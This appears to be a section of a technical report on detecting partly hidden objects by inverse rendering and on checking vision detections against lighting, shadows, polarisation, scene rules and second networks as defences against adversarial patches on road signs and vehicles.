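Researchers have used other kinds of knowledge to make visible-light recognition more robust. Zhao and colleagues cite methods based on the shapes of parts, logical rules for traffic signs and causal relations, but none based on reflection. The German project KI Wissen (2021 to 2023) worked on building knowledge into the neural networks of automated vehicles, but there is no known published experiment from the project in which a detector used the laws of reflection.

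## Recognising partly hidden objects by explaining the image

Most detectors go from pixels to a box and a class. Recognition by rendering also goes from a proposed scene to pixels. A program proposes an object, its pose (position and orientation) and its lighting, then computes the image that this scene would produce. It compares this prediction with the photograph, adjusts the proposal to reduce the difference, and repeats. The final comparison shows which regions of the photograph match the prediction and which do not, such as those where something else covers the object.

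### Predicting the image and comparing

In its simplest form, the program searches for the proposal with the smallest total error:

$$\min_{o,\,m,\,\ell}\ \sum_i \big(I_i - \hat I_i(o, m, \ell)\big)^2$$

Here $I_i$ is the recorded brightness of pixel $i$, and $\hat I_i$ is the brightness the program predicts for object $o$, pose $m$ and light $\ell$.

Suppose the object is the matte cylinder with an albedo of 0.6, and the lamp shines from 60° to the right. The brightness is 0.30 in the middle, 0.52 at 30° to the right and 0.60 at 60°. If the program starts with a lamp at the camera, it predicts 0.60, 0.52 and 0.30, for a total squared error of 0.18. Moving the lamp 30° to the right changes the prediction to 0.52, 0.60 and 0.52 and cuts the error to 0.06. At 60° the error is zero, so the program has found the lamp's direction using only the forward reflection law. If shape and albedo are also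 unknown, several combinations of shape, albedo and lighting can fit equally well, as in any inverse rendering.

*Perception through Cognitive Emulation* (Kenghagho, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to robots in kitchens and medical laboratories. The system starts from a short description of the situation and uses stored everyday knowledge to work out which objects are probably present. It builds several candidate scenes in a game engine, simulates what the robot's sensors would record in each, and keeps the scenes that best match the real data. The researchers found that comparing pixels directly was inadequate, because equivalent scenes can produce very different pixel values. They added an attention mechanism based on Gestalt principles, which describe how people group visual elements into wholes.

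In *NeMo*, Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille (2021) describe further problems with comparing pixels. A saloon car needs a different model from a hatchback, since small differences in shape produce errors even when the pose is right. The error also has many local minima, where the search can stop at a wrong pose. They cite a 2018 method by Bernhard Egger and colleagues that fits rendered faces to photographs, allows for occlusion and includes a prior on illumination. That combination is close to a reflection prior for partly hidden objects, but the method analyses faces rather than detecting objects in general.

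### Letting some parts go unexplained

A strict comparison penalises an object for being partly hidden. Suppose a car has ten parts and a lorry hides four of them. Each visible part matches the prediction and scores +1. Each hidden part scores −3, because the side of the lorry looks nothing like the expected doors and wheels. The total is −6, so a program that accepts only positive totals rejects the car.

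An outlier model offers another explanation for such regions. It describes ordinary image content that is not part of the object and fits almost anything moderately well. Here it gives each hidden part a score of −0.5.

| | Six visible parts | Four hidden parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an outlier model | +6 | −12 | −6 |
| With an outlier model | +6 | −2 | +4 |

At each position $i$, the program takes the better of the object's score $E_i$ and the outlier model's score $O_i$:

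$$S = \sum_i \max(E_i, O_i)$$

The penalty for an unexplained part has to be large enough to prevent false detections. If $n$ of the ten parts match, the total is $n - 0.5(10 - n)$, which is positive when at least four parts match. If the outlier model subtracted only 0.1 per unexplained part, one matching part would be enough, and a wheel leaning against a wall would be detected as a car.

Even a reasonable outlier penalty makes similar objects harder to distinguish. Suppose two speed-limit signs share nine of their ten parts and differ in one digit. An unobstructed sign scores 10 for the correct class. For the wrong class, it scores 9 − 3 = 6 without an outlier model and 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 with one, because the differing digit is treated as an outlier and penalised less. The correct class's lead shrinks from 4 to 1.5.

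### Compositional networks

*Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues, 2020) builds this rule into a network called CompositionalNet. An ordinary image network first turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, lists of numbers that describe the visual pattern around each position. CompositionalNet compares each vector with a learned dictionary of typical patterns, many of which match recognisable parts, such as the top of a bicycle wheel or the side of a school bus. Each class has four templates, usually for different viewpoints, that record which patterns to expect at each position. The network also has five occluder models, learned from photographs without the target objects, and at each position it checks whether the template or an occluder model fits the vector better. This gives a map of the hidden regions without training on labelled occluders.

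The researchers trained networks on unobstructed vehicles from PASCAL3D+, a collection of photographs of man-made objects with known poses. They then tested the networks on vehicles with other objects pasted over them, and on photographs of vehicles that really were partly hidden. The table gives the percentage of vehicles classified correctly by ResNeXt, an ordinary network, and by a CompositionalNet that uses ResNeXt's features.

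| Share of vehicle hidden | Pasted objects: ResNeXt | Pasted objects: CompositionalNet | Real occlusion: ResNeXt | Real occlusion: CompositionalNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| 20–40% | 94.5 | 98.0 | 90.7 | 94.0 |
| 40–60% | 76.7 | 93.0 | 85.9 | 93.5 |
| 60–80% | 55.9 | 83.3 | 75.3 | 87.7 |

Ordinary data augmentation closed most of the gap between the two networks on real occlusion. When the researchers trained both on vehicles from the same source as the real test images, with artificial occluders pasted over the vehicles, accuracy under the heaviest occlusion rose to 89.0% for ResNeXt and 91.8% for CompositionalNet. Only 73 test images have occlusion that heavy, so the difference is two images.

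The advantage was also smaller with more varied objects. On 100 classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the better CompositionalNet correctly classified 16.0% of the most heavily hidden objects, compared with 10.5% for ResNeXt trained with random parts of the images blanked out. ResNeXt was more accurate on unobstructed objects, at 97.1% compared with 94.2%.

Detection is harder than classification because the network must also place a box around the object. A standard detector often proposes a box around only the visible part, which misaligns the template. In CompositionalNet, the visible parts vote for the object's centre and two opposite corners of its box. For instance, a front wheel and a windscreen indicate roughly where the hidden rear of a car should end.

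Background can also mislead a detector when little of the object is visible. Aeroplanes usually appear against blue sky, so a network may detect an aeroplane where there is only sky. Kortylewski and colleagues therefore modelled the object and its surroundings separately and reduced the weight of the surroundings from 0.5 to 0.2. The table gives AP50 scores for vehicles with real occlusion.

| Detector | Nothing hidden | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
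|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77.2 | 59.0 | 40.8 | 24.6 |
| Faster R-CNN trained with pasted occluders | 82.5 | 66.0 | 50.7 | 45.6 |
| CompositionalNet with standard box proposals | 60.0 | 49.7 | 45.4 | 38.6 |
| CompositionalNet with voting, background weight 0.5 | 81.6 | 70.8 | 51.7 | 40.4 |
| CompositionalNet with voting, background weight 0.2 | 86.8 | 77.8 | 65.4 | 59.6 |

The version of CompositionalNet with standard proposals did worse than plain Faster R-CNN when little was hidden, so tolerating unexplained regions was not enough by itself. Voting and a lower background weight produced most of the improvement. In a separate test with pasted occluders, Faster R-CNN still did better on unobstructed vehicles, scoring 98.0 to CompositionalNet's 92.6. These results date from 2020 and do not show how CompositionalNet would compare with current detectors.

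### Neural mesh models

CompositionalNet stores flat templates for a few viewpoints, whereas NeMo, by Wang and colleagues, uses a three-dimensional mesh with a feature vector at each corner point. For a proposed pose, NeMo renders features instead of colours and compares them with the features of the photograph. An outlier variable lets a background model explain any position where the mesh fits badly. NeMo scores 144 starting poses, then adjusts the best one step by step, which takes about eight seconds per image on one graphics processor.

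NeMo is given the object's class, centre and size, so it estimates only which way the object faces. With nothing hidden, 86.7% of its best version's estimates were within 30° of the true direction, compared with 89.4% for StarMap, which locates a few key points. With 60–80% of the object hidden, NeMo reached 47.1% and StarMap 22.9%. A ResNet-50 trained separately for each class reached 43.1%, so NeMo's gain over a fairly simple network was small at that level of occlusion.

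The outlier model contributed only part of NeMo's robustness. Removing it lowered accuracy under the heaviest occlusion from 47.1% to 44.4%, while replacing NeMo's specially trained features with standard ones lowered accuracy to 26.9%. This training makes the features of different parts distinct, so those of a front tyre do not match those of a rear one. The outlier model may matter less here than in detection because an occluder lowers the scores of many poses of the same object by similar amounts, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

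The best version of NeMo used plain boxes instead of detailed meshes. This works because the features hardly depend on the exact shape of the surface. A method that predicts shading could not use boxes, because a box has only six surface normals while the curved body of a car has a continuous range.

Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to classification in *NOVUM*, which represents each class as soft three-dimensional blobs arranged on a box, each with a feature vector. For each class, the network compares every position in the image with the class's blobs and with a shared set of background features, keeps the better match, and adds up the results, much as in the ten-part example. Classification is fast because it ignores the arrangement of the blobs, and the network uses rendering only afterwards, to estimate the pose. Jesslen and colleagues report that it is more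 robust than standard networks to occlusion and other unfamiliar conditions. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025) describes a later classifier, CAVE, which replaces the thousands of vectors with a smaller representative set so that people can see which parts supported a decision.

All these networks compare learned features and do not model reflected brightness. They have no separate values for albedo or the direction of the light, and NeMo is trained to make its features insensitive to an object's colour. They therefore cannot test whether the shading on a door is physically possible. Their results support giving a network knowledge of how an object's parts fit together and allowing for missing parts, but they are not evidence for a reflection prior.

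### Inferring hidden objects from their shadows

Light can provide evidence about an object that the camera cannot see. For example, a pedestrian behind a parked van may cast a shadow onto the open road. *Shadows Shed Light on 3D Objects* (Liu, Menon and colleagues, 2022) uses rendering to find shapes that could have cast a given shadow.

Their method searches over a shape, its pose and the position of the lamp. A network trained on three-dimensional models of one category, such as chairs, turns 128 numbers into a shape by giving the probability that any point in space lies inside the object. To predict the shadow, the program follows a ray from the lamp to each point on the ground, checks 128 places along it, and takes the highest probability. If that value is close to 1, the object blocks the ray and the ground there is dark. The program compares the predicted shadow with the real one and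 adjusts the shape, pose and lamp position for up to 300 steps.

Different objects can cast the same visible shadow. If a lamp hangs 6 m above the ground, a 2 m post 4 m from the point below the lamp casts a shadow that ends 6 m from that point. A 1 m post 5 m from that point casts a shadow that ends in the same place. Someone who can see the foot of the post can tell the two apart, but a parked van may hide the foot. Liu and colleagues run the search from several starting points to get several possible explanations, and rely on the shape network to rule out unlikely objects.

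They measured the share of volume that the estimated and true shapes had in common, divided by the total volume the two occupied. On computer-generated scenes with the lamp and pose known, the results were:

| Method | Cars | Chairs | All four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shape from the category | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Direct prediction from the shadow | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Search for a shape that explains the shadow | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
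| Different method, given the full image of the object | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

For cars, the shadow alone was almost as informative as the full image. Chairs were harder, perhaps because a shadow merges thin legs and arms. The method also works when the light source and the object's pose are unknown, and Liu and colleagues demonstrate it on real photographs.

This method uses only one fact about the physics of light, that solid objects block it, and does not predict how brightly a surface reflects. The quantitative test assumes that the object's category is known, so it measures reconstruction rather than detection. A detector would first have to find the shadow and decide whether a visible object had cast it.

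### Treating a sticker as a hidden region

The outlier model treats a region that fails to match the same way whatever the cause. If a sticker covers three of the car's ten parts, the car scores 7 − 1.5 = 5.5, the same as if a bush had hidden them.

The rule also limits how much a sticker can help a wrong class. Suppose the three covered regions imitate parts of a bus perfectly, and cars and buses have no parts in common. The bus gains 3 points there but loses 0.5 at each of the other seven positions, for a total of −0.5. The car still wins by 6 points. The attacker would have to cover half the parts to force a tie. An ordinary network has no such limit, so a strong response to one small region can decide the result.

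In *Robustness Out of the Box*, Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) tested CompositionalNets against two black-box attacks that use digital patches. One attack used reinforcement learning to choose textures and positions, and the other, Sparse-RS, used random search to choose pixel values and positions. The table shows how often each attack caused a network to misclassify an image, as a percentage of the PASCAL3D+ images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

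| Attack and area covered | VGG-16 | VGG-16 with adversarial training | CompositionalNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One texture patch, 1% | 33.6 | 13.1 | 2.7 |
| One texture patch, 10% | 91.6 | 34.2 | 7.8 |
| Four texture patches, 10% in total | 95.4 | 79.5 | 24.9 |
| Eight texture patches, 10% in total | 94.1 | 95.7 | 49.2 |
| One texture patch, 50% | 100.0 | 96.1 | 71.8 |
| One Sparse-RS patch, 10% | 99.6 | 75.4 | 18.0 |

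CompositionalNet resisted these attacks without training on any patches. Splitting the same area into eight patches made the attack much more successful. This fits the ten-part picture, because eight small patches can disrupt more parts than one large patch. In one example, the attacker covered a vehicle with pictures of wheels, and the network treated them as occluders, since a wheel in the wrong place does not match the template. A convincing wheel in the right place would match, and an attacker with access to the templates could search for such patterns. These experiments did not test that kind of attack.

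A network that tolerates differences can confuse similar objects, as happened with traffic signs. The basic CompositionalNet classified only 61.7% of unaltered signs correctly, compared with 95.2% for VGG-16. Cosgrove and colleagues attribute the errors to features that speed-limit signs share. They raised accuracy to 93.0% by making the features more specific to each class and by using CompositionalNet only when an ordinary network's confidence fell below 0.95. But the resulting system had lost most of its robustness. Texture patches covering 1% of the image succeeded in 64.4% of cases and Sparse-RS patches of the same size in 75.8%, compared with 79.9% and 79.4% for the adversarially trained VGG-16. In some failures the network located the patch correctly but still chose the wrong sign, because the patch hid the part that distinguished it from the right one. The researchers suggest that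 a network could report uncertainty when much of an object is hidden.

These tests used image classifiers and digital patches, so they do not show how well a CompositionalNet detector would find an object with a printed sticker on it.

### Covering a sticker once it has been found

If another method has already located a sticker, software can cover it before the object detector runs. *Adversarial Patch Robustness against Occlusion* (Bunzel and Gelbing, 2025) tested this on APRICOT, a set of photographs containing printed adversarial patches, and on COCO photographs with a digital patch called robust DPatch. Bunzel and Gelbing laid digital covers of different sizes and colours over the patches and found that covering a located patch could neutralise it.

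The alternative is inpainting, in which software fills the region with an invented continuation of the surroundings. Bunzel and Gelbing found that a plain cover needed less computation and avoided many of the false detections caused when a diffusion model, a type of image generator, generated objects in the filled region.

The colour of whatever covers an object may affect what the network recognises. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) placed stripes over 80 photographs, each of a different class of object. They made three versions of each photograph, with stripes in black, a colour from the object or a colour from the surrounding scene. The visible parts of the object were identical in all three, so any difference in recognition came from the stripes' colour.

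The researchers showed 165 people a striped image and then an unobstructed one, for 150 milliseconds each, and asked whether both showed the same kind of object. People answered correctly 93.0% of the time without stripes, 87.4% with black stripes, 87.1% with object-coloured stripes and 85.5% with scene-coloured stripes. Among the three stripe colours, only the difference between black and scene-coloured was statistically significant.

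Older convolutional networks showed the opposite pattern, doing worst under black stripes and best under scene-coloured ones. The transformers ViT and MaxViT, like people, did slightly worse with scene colours, but Swin, another transformer, behaved more like the convolutional networks. Whether a black cover is a reasonable choice may therefore depend on the network. King and colleagues tested classification, so detectors may respond differently. They also used flat colours taken from the image, which combine albedo with lighting, so the results do not show whether a cover with realistic shading would work better.

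Training on images with patches added can reduce the effect of coloured patches. A ResNet-18 trained without patches correctly classified 61.6% of small images that had patches in colours taken from the same image. Training with black patches raised this to 62.3%, and training with patches in each image's own colours raised it to 65.7%.

A cover of any colour removes a sticker's misleading pattern but cannot restore the surface underneath, so the attack becomes ordinary occlusion. If the cover extends beyond the sticker, it hides more of the object. In the ten-part example, a cover over three parts leaves seven visible. The car then scores 7 − 9 = −2 without an outlier model, so the program still misses it, but 5.5 with one, which is enough for the program to detect it.

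## Checking a detection against the laws of reflection

Recognition by rendering searches for the scene that best explains a photograph. A plausibility check starts with the object the detector has already proposed and only tests whether the light in the image fits that object.

### The steps of the check

For each reported object, a program could work through six steps:

1. Take the box and the class from the detector.
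2. Choose a three-dimensional model for the class and fit it to the box, which gives a surface normal for every pixel.
3. Estimate the lighting from other surfaces in the scene, for example as the nine numbers that describe the shading of a matte object.
4. Predict each pixel's brightness from the normals, the lighting and an albedo for each painted area.
5. Measure the mismatch between the predicted and recorded brightness.
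6. Compare the mismatch with two thresholds. Accept the detection below the lower one and flag it above the higher one. In between, ask another sensor, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

A simple measure of mismatch is the typical error divided by the average brightness:

$$D = \frac{1}{\bar I}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(I_i - \hat I_i)^2}$$

Here $I_i$ is the recorded brightness of pixel $i$, $\hat I_i$ is the predicted brightness, $\bar I$ is the average recorded brightness, and $N$ is the number of pixels.

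Suppose a detector reports a bollard, a short upright post, but the object is a flat grey board with a brightness of 0.60 everywhere. Other objects show that the light comes from the direction of the camera. The program doesn't know the albedo, so it picks the value that makes a matte cylinder best match the image.

| | 60° left | 30° left | Middle | 30° right | 60° right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
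| Predicted for a cylinder | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Recorded from the board | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The mismatch is 27%, so with thresholds of 10% and 25%, the program would flag the detection. A real matte cylinder would have a mismatch of zero.

The result depends on estimating the lighting from elsewhere in the scene. If the program used the board alone, the estimate could be equal light from all directions, as under a heavily overcast sky. A cylinder in that light has the same brightness all over, so the program would find no mismatch. The program must also let albedo vary across an object, or it would flag every van with a logo. But once it fits a separate albedo to each painted area, a well-attached matte sticker passes, because it reflects light by the same law as paint.

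The thresholds also have to tolerate errors that occur even when a detection is correct, such as those from fitting a saloon-car model to a hatchback. Occlusion causes larger errors. If a lorry hides half of a car, the lorry's brightness will not match the car model, and the program will flag a correct detection unless it leaves the hidden region out of the calculation. To do that, it needs something like the outlier model used in recognition by rendering.

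A missed object has no box to check, so the program must also search the rest of the image to find a hidden stop sign. It could examine the candidates that the detector discarded for low confidence, but YOLO v2 produces 1,805 candidates per image, and a check that wrongly accepted 1% of them would add about 18 false objects.

There is no known published test of this whole sequence on an object detector. The steps that estimate and compare lighting come from photo forensics, where researchers have tested them on altered photographs.

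### Lighting in altered photographs

Matching the lighting is hard when someone pastes together photographs of two people. *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting inconsistencies in light* (Johnson and Farid, 2005) showed how to estimate the direction of a light source from a single image, so an analyst can compare the direction of the light on each person.

The brightness along an object's outline can show where the light comes from without a three-dimensional model. At the outline, the surface turns edge-on to the camera, so its normal lies in the image plane, perpendicular to the outline. If a matte ball is brightest along the upper left of its outline, the light comes from the upper left.

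*Exposing Digital Forgeries in Complex Lighting Environments* (Johnson and Farid, 2007) extended the idea from a single lamp to more complex lighting, which it described with nine numbers. The outline supplies only five, because none of its normals points towards the camera. *Exposing digital forgeries through specular highlights on the eye* (Johnson and Farid, 2007) used the position of the highlight on a person's eye to estimate the direction of the light.

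Shadows provide another test. A straight line from the tip of a post's shadow through the tip of the post leads back to the lamp, and in a photograph all such lines should meet at the lamp's position in the image plane. *Exposing Photo Manipulation with Inconsistent Shadows* (Kee, O'Brien and Farid, 2013) combines such constraints from cast and attached shadows into a linear program. If no lamp position satisfies every constraint, the shadows are inconsistent with a single light.

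Fan, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *3D Lighting-Based Image Forgery Detection Using Shape-from-Shading*, estimated all nine lighting numbers. Their method starts with a rough guess at the surface normals, estimates the main part of the lighting, adjusts the normals to fit the brightness, smooths them, and repeats. It then writes the brightness of all the pixels as

$$\mathbf{I} = M\boldsymbol{\ell}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\ell} = (M^{\mathsf T}M)^{-1}M^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{I}$$

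where $\boldsymbol{\ell}$ holds the nine lighting numbers and each row of $M$ holds the nine quantities computed from one pixel's normal. The second equation gives the lighting that fits best. With thousands of pixels and only nine unknowns, errors in individual normals tend to average out.

One test of the method used a composite made by inserting two swans into a photograph with umbrellas. The lighting difference ranges from 0, for identical lighting, to a maximum of 1.

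| Objects compared | Difference in lighting, over the three colours |
|---|---|
| The two swans | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| The two umbrellas | 0.003 to 0.006 |
| A swan and an umbrella | 0.30 to 0.48 |

The gap is large, but it comes from a single composite. On computer-rendered images of a matte rabbit figure in 11 lighting environments, the average error was about 0.03. The rabbit has hollows, which the method assumes are absent, but rendered images lack many other complications of real photographs.

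Fan and colleagues also showed how to fool a check that uses only the outline. They rendered two spheres in different lighting, with a measured difference of 0.24. After they changed the brightness near the edge of one sphere, the outline method measured a difference of only 0.00003, although the middle of that sphere still showed the original lighting.

Analysts first applied lighting tests by hand, and later methods automated more of the work. *Recent Advances in Digital Image and Video Forensics, Anti-forensics and Counter Anti-forensics* (2024) describes a method that divides an image into blocks and compares the estimated colour of the light in each. Another method used lighting, colour, texture and shape to identify pasted faces with up to 94% accuracy. Earlier experiments cited in *Humans Are Easily Fooled by Digital Images* (2015) found that people without such tools are poor at noticing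 inconsistent shadows and reflections.

### From photographs to a live camera

An object pasted into a photograph keeps the lighting of the photograph it came from. A real sticker is lit by the same sun as the car it is on, so comparing their lighting does not reveal the sticker. The comparison should work better on pictures of objects. If a bus carries a large photograph of a pedestrian lit from the left, and the real sun is on the right, the pedestrian's shading doesn't match that of the parked cars nearby. A detector might report a person there, and a lighting check could flag the detection.

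A vehicle has some information that a forensic analyst usually lacks. It can calculate the sun's position from the time and its location, and its software can read the sensor's values before image processing distorts them. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, had to assume that a camera's response is proportional to the light. They also assumed distant lighting and convex, matte objects with a single albedo, but streetlights and headlamps are close to the objects they light, and cars are glossy, with hollows and logos.

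Two objects in an unaltered street are also often lit differently. One pedestrian may stand in the sun and another in the shade of a building, lit mostly by blue sky. A live check would have to detect the shade before comparing the two, whereas an analyst can choose suitable objects by hand and take as long as necessary.

### Comparing two networks

Several research groups have tested plausibility checks that do not use reflection. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) run an object detector alongside an instance segmentation network, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. An attack designed for one network often affects the other differently, so they check whether the two networks' outputs disagree.

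Two reports match if they have the same class and their boxes overlap sufficiently, for example with an IoU above 0.5. With $m$ matches, $N_{\text{det}}$ objects from the detector and $N_{\text{seg}}$ from the segmentation network, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of $m/N_{\text{det}}$ and $m/N_{\text{seg}}$, which simplifies to

$$C = \frac{2m}{N_{\text{det}} + N_{\text{seg}}}$$

If the detector finds ten objects, the segmentation network finds eight, and six match, the score is 2 × 6 / (10 + 8), or 0.67. The check flags any image that scores below a threshold. In one example, a threshold of 0.75 would have flagged some clean images, and a threshold of 0.2 would have missed some attacks.

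In their main test, Chen and colleagues tried 30 pairs of networks on 1,000 driving photographs, using digital attacks that made small changes to the whole image. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a random attacked image scores lower than a random clean one. The AUC exceeded 85% for every pair and reached 99.9% for the best. The best pairs combined networks with similar designs, which is surprising because an attack on one such network usually harms the other too. However, the attacks produced false objects of different numbers, sizes and classes in the two networks, so their outputs still differed. The AUC was still 95% against an adaptive attack that was also designed to make the two networks' outputs match.

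In another test, a car with a front camera approached a printed stop sign from 50 metres away. The sign had a pattern designed to fool the detector. The detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation network still found it, and the check logged an alert without passing it to the driving system. This was a single physical demonstration, with no rates for caught attacks or false alarms.

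Because the segmentation network searches the whole image, this check can find an object that the detector missed. But in a busy street, one missed object may lower the overall score only slightly. If both networks find the same nine objects and only the segmentation network finds the stop sign, the score is 18/19, or 0.95. One of the pairs in the study scored 0.91 on clean images, so the attack would look normal. Raising an alarm for every unmatched object would catch such misses, but it would also turn each ordinary disagreement into a false alarm.

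### Rules about scenes

People also use context to reject an implausible detection. An object with doors and windows that stands on railway tracks is probably a train, even if a network calls it a cat. Yang, Kerce and Fekri, in *LOGICDEF*, express such knowledge as logical rules over a scene graph, a list of the objects in an image and the relations between them. Their rule for a train is

$$\text{Train}(X) \leftarrow \text{Has}(X,Y) \wedge \text{Door}(Y) \wedge \text{On}(X,Z) \wedge \text{Tracks}(Z)$$

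which means that $X$ is a train if it has a door and is on tracks. The software learns some rules from labelled images and takes others from ConceptNet, a public collection of common-sense facts. Each satisfied rule raises the probability of its class by a factor that depends on how reliable the rule is:

$$p_{\text{new}}(C) \propto p_{\text{old}}(C)\,\exp\Big(20\sum_j \lambda_j R_j\Big)$$

$R_j$ is 1 if rule $j$ for class $C$ is satisfied and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda_j$ is the rule's precision. A single satisfied rule with a precision of 0.94 multiplies the class's probability by about 150 million before rescaling, so it can easily override the network's prediction. To limit the damage from a bad rule, the software considers only the classes that look most similar to the object (15 in the main tests).

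Yang and colleagues tested the method on a classifier with 150 classes, using digital patches that covered up to 20% of an object's region.

| Test | Correct classifications |
|---|---|
| No attack | 36.1% |
| Patch, with adversarial training | 15.2% |
| Patch, with rules and relations estimated by a network | 31.6% |
| Patch, with rules and relations from human annotators | 34.9% |

The rules restored most of the lost accuracy. For buildings, accuracy with the patch and the annotators' relations was 80.4%, higher than the 63.9% without any attack. The rules therefore supplied information the classifier lacked, so part of the improvement is not resistance to the patch. The test also used the correct boxes for all objects, so it cannot show whether rules would help when a detector misses an object.

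*Plants Don't Walk on the Street* (Adilova, Schulz et al., 2021) applies softer rules to traffic scenes, giving each statement a truth value between 0 and 1. One rule makes an object more likely to be a pedestrian if there is pavement underneath it. If "pavement underneath" has a value of 0.9 and "pedestrian" only 0.4, the shortfall is 0.5. The software squares the shortfall and multiplies it by the rule's weight of 0.957, which gives a penalty of 0.24. It then looks for the classes that give the smallest total penalty.

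The rules' weights are learned from training images, so a low weight can reveal a poor rule. For example, being near a traffic sign was expected to make an object more likely to be a pedestrian, but that rule received a weight of only 0.00014. The tests used artificial brightness, fog, frost and snow, but no attacks. As the images got worse, the rules' scores hardly changed, while the segmentation network's scores fell sharply. However, the object regions came from the correct labels and stayed intact under every distortion. Added brightness and snow even raised the rules' confidence scores for traffic signs, because white is one of the clues for a sign.

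This framework could also include reflection by adding a statement whose value, between 0 and 1, measures how well an object's shading fits its reported shape. That value could then be weighed against the evidence from context. In *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) propose a related system that jointly detects objects and builds a scene graph to protect a vehicle's picture of its surroundings.

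### Counting shapes on a sign

Some checks look for traces of one particular attack, such as the strong speckle a laser leaves. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, shone an infrared flashlight through a printed transparent film to project a pattern onto a road sign. Cameras without infrared filters recorded the pattern, but people could not see it. The equipment cost less than $50. The flashlight leaves no strong speckle, so a speckle check would miss this attack.

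The pattern adds many small shapes to the sign. Zimmer and colleagues used Segment Anything, a general segmentation network, to count the shapes in an image of the sign, and flagged the image if the count exceeded a threshold. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Camera | Clean images | Attacked images | Attacks missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 54 | 400 | 2.1% | 99% |
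| In a moving car | 476 | 1,158 | 25.3% | 85% |

The researchers suggest the check did worse from the car because some signs were up to 30 metres away and too small to segment well. They chose the thresholds using the same images, so the check would probably do worse on new ones. The check also uses no physics of infrared light, so it would count the shapes in graffiti or leaf shadows in the same way.

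### Measuring polarisation

An ordinary camera records the intensity and colour of light but not its polarisation, the direction in which its waves oscillate. Light from the sun oscillates in all directions. When it bounces at an angle off a smooth surface such as glass or varnish, it usually oscillates more strongly in one direction. Light that scatters many times inside a matte material oscillates almost equally in all directions.

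Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PolarVLM*, describe how a polarisation camera measures the effect. Tiny filters on the sensor record the light at four angles, 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. From these readings the software calculates the degree of polarisation $P$, which is 0 for unpolarised light and 1 for fully polarised light:

$$P = \frac{\sqrt{(I_{0} - I_{90})^2 + (I_{45} - I_{135})^2}}{I_{0} + I_{90}}$$

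Suppose a glossy car door and a matte sticker look equally bright:

| | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | Total brightness | Degree of polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glossy door | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Matte sticker | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

A polarisation camera can show a change of material even where the brightness is the same. But that change, like a gap in a highlight, could come from either an adversarial sticker or a matte logo.

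The angle of polarisation may be more useful for checking shape, because it depends on which way the surface tilts in the image. The angle should vary across a glossy ball but stay nearly constant across a flat board, even one printed with a picture of a ball. However, the angle repeats every 180°, so surfaces that tilt in opposite directions can give the same reading. The side of an upright bollard tilts only left or right, so its angle would also stay nearly constant and would not distinguish it from a board.

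Li and colleagues added polarisation to a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. The model did 25.4% better overall than a version trained with ordinary colour images, 26.6% better at recognising reflections and 34.0% better at counting panes of glass. These results show that polarisation helps a network interpret shiny and transparent surfaces, but they do not cover adversarial stickers or a standard object detector.

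Polarising filters might also help detect retroreflective patches, which shine brightly in a car's headlights. A filter on the headlamp would make its light oscillate in one direction, and a second filter on the camera, turned by 90°, would block any light that came back unchanged. Matte paint scrambles the polarisation, so about half of its reflected light would still pass. A patch that preserved the polarisation would darken relative to the paint around it. This is a prediction from optics rather than a test result. Some prismatic materials alter the polarisation of the light they return. Real road signs are retroreflective too, so the filters could darken the sign along with the patch. The headlamp filter would also absorb about half of the headlamp's light.

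### Why most alarms would be false

Attacks are probably rare, and this makes even an accurate check hard to use. Suppose that attacks appear in 1 of every 10,000 frames, and that a check catches 95% of them but also raises a false alarm in 1% of clean frames. A million frames would contain:

| | Frames | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 95 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

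Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.9%) are real. At 30 frames per second, a million frames take a little over nine hours, with a false alarm about every three seconds. A car can't brake hard at each of them. Checking each alarm against another sensor is more practical, provided that the sensor responds quickly.

Catching more attacks barely helps, because 99% of the alarms would be false even if the check caught every attack. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the check raised a false alarm in 0.01% of clean frames, there would be about 100 false alarms and 95 real ones, so nearly half of all alarms would be real.

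Published test sets can hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. In the moving-car test by Zimmer and colleagues, 71% of the images were attacked. Their results imply about 865 correct alarms and 16 false ones, so 98% of the alarms were real. If only 1 in 10,000 images were attacked, about 0.2% of the same check's alarms would be real. Forensic analysts have less of this problem because they usually examine photographs that someone already suspects.

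### Combining frames

In a video, the program can check the same object in several frames and raise an alarm only after three suspicious frames in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 1% to 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, while the check would still catch 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 86%, of attacks that last three frames.

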